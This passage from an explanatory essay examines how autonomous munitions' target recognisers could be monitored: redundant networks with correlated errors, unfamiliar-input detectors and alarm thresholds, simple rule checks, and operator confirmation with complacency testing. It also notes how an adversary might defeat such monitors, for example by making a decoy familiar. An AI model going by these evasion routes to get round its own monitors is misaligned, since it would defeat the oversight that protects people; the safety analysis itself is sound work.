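A monitor that checks limits on area, time or altitude relies on instruments whose errors engineers can measure. No instrument measures whether a vehicle is military or whether the people beside it are civilians, so a monitor that checks limits on targets needs its own perception system, probably another trained network.

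Detecting that the recogniser is wrong is harder than choosing what the munition should do instead, because not attacking is usually safe. A ship's last defence against a missile is an exception, since holding fire could let the missile sink the ship.

Suppose the recogniser mislabels one civilian vehicle in 1,000 as armoured, and a second network, which uses radar instead of a camera, makes the same mistake with one in 100. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong about one vehicle in 100,000. But if the second network also mislabelled half of the vehicles that the first did, it would prevent only half the mistakes, and both would be wrong about one vehicle in 2,000.

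Testers would struggle to tell these possibilities apart, because they would need to show the first network about 100,000 civilian vehicles to collect 100 mistakes on which to test the second. Retraining both networks on the same new data might also give them the same new faults.

Simpler checks can still rule out some wrong targets. The monitor could block any strike near a hospital on its map or near a friendly transponder. It could also estimate a vehicle's length and reject anything as long as a 12-metre city bus. None of these checks would protect a minibus on an open road. Even measuring length requires software to distinguish the vehicle from its shadow.

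### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A detector of unfamiliar inputs checks whether a picture resembles those the recogniser trained on, rather than identifying the vehicle. If the picture doesn't, the munition holds fire or signals for help. In one common method, the makers store the internal measurements that the network computes for each training picture just before its final scores. The detector raises an alarm when a new picture's measurements are too far from all the stored ones.

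Someone has to decide how unfamiliar a vehicle must be before the detector flags it. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 vehicles are unfamiliar and the detector flags 90% of them, but also flags 5% of the familiar ones. It raises 18 correct alarms and 49 false ones. This is acceptable if each alarm only makes the munition look for another target. It is worse if each alarm goes to an operator, who would find nearly three-quarters of them false and might start dismissing them, much as pilots might turn off a collision-avoidance system that kept intervening.

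The 90% is also less certain than it looks, because testers can measure it only for unfamiliar things they have thought of, and an enemy will look for others. Unfamiliarity is also an unreliable sign of error. A tank under a new cover may look unfamiliar and still get the right label, while a tractor disguised as a tank may look familiar and get the wrong one. Finally, training encourages a network to keep only the differences that helped it sort its training pictures, so if it never had to tell ambulances from troop carriers, their measurements may be nearly identical.

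Learning during a mission would weaken the detector further if its store of familiar examples also grew, because an enemy could make a decoy familiar by showing it often enough. Freezing the store is safer, even if the recogniser changes.

Some checks for unfamiliar conditions don't require machine learning. For the Air Force program that did badly on near-vertical views, a few lines of code could have compared the sensor's angle with the range of angles in the training data and rejected any input outside that range. The same kind of check would work for altitude and light level. Engineers should probably install these checks first, since they can test them exhaustively.

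### Asking a person to confirm

When an operator has to confirm each strike, the operator acts as the monitor and the backup is to do nothing. If retraining has introduced a fault into the recogniser, the result is a bad proposal instead of an immediate attack. The operator can also use context that the recogniser wasn't trained on, such as a queue of children beside the vehicle.

An operator needs time and a working radio link to confirm a target. If one operator supervises 50 munitions and each proposes a target every five minutes, ten proposals arrive each minute, which leaves six seconds for each. If jamming cuts the link, the munition can either hold fire, which gives up much of the reason for making it autonomous, or attack without confirmation when it may also have lost satellite positioning.

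Even with enough time and a working link, operators may miss mistakes. A disguise that fools the recogniser may fool them too, and an operator who has approved several hundred correct proposals in a row may approve the next one without checking it carefully.

Armed forces can at least measure this during exercises, by slipping recorded pictures of buses in among the real proposals and counting how many the operators approve. If operators rejected all of 29 pictures, testers could say with 95% confidence that operators catch at least 90% of mistakes of this kind. That result would hold only for the conditions of the exercise, and operators would probably be more tired by the third week of a battle.
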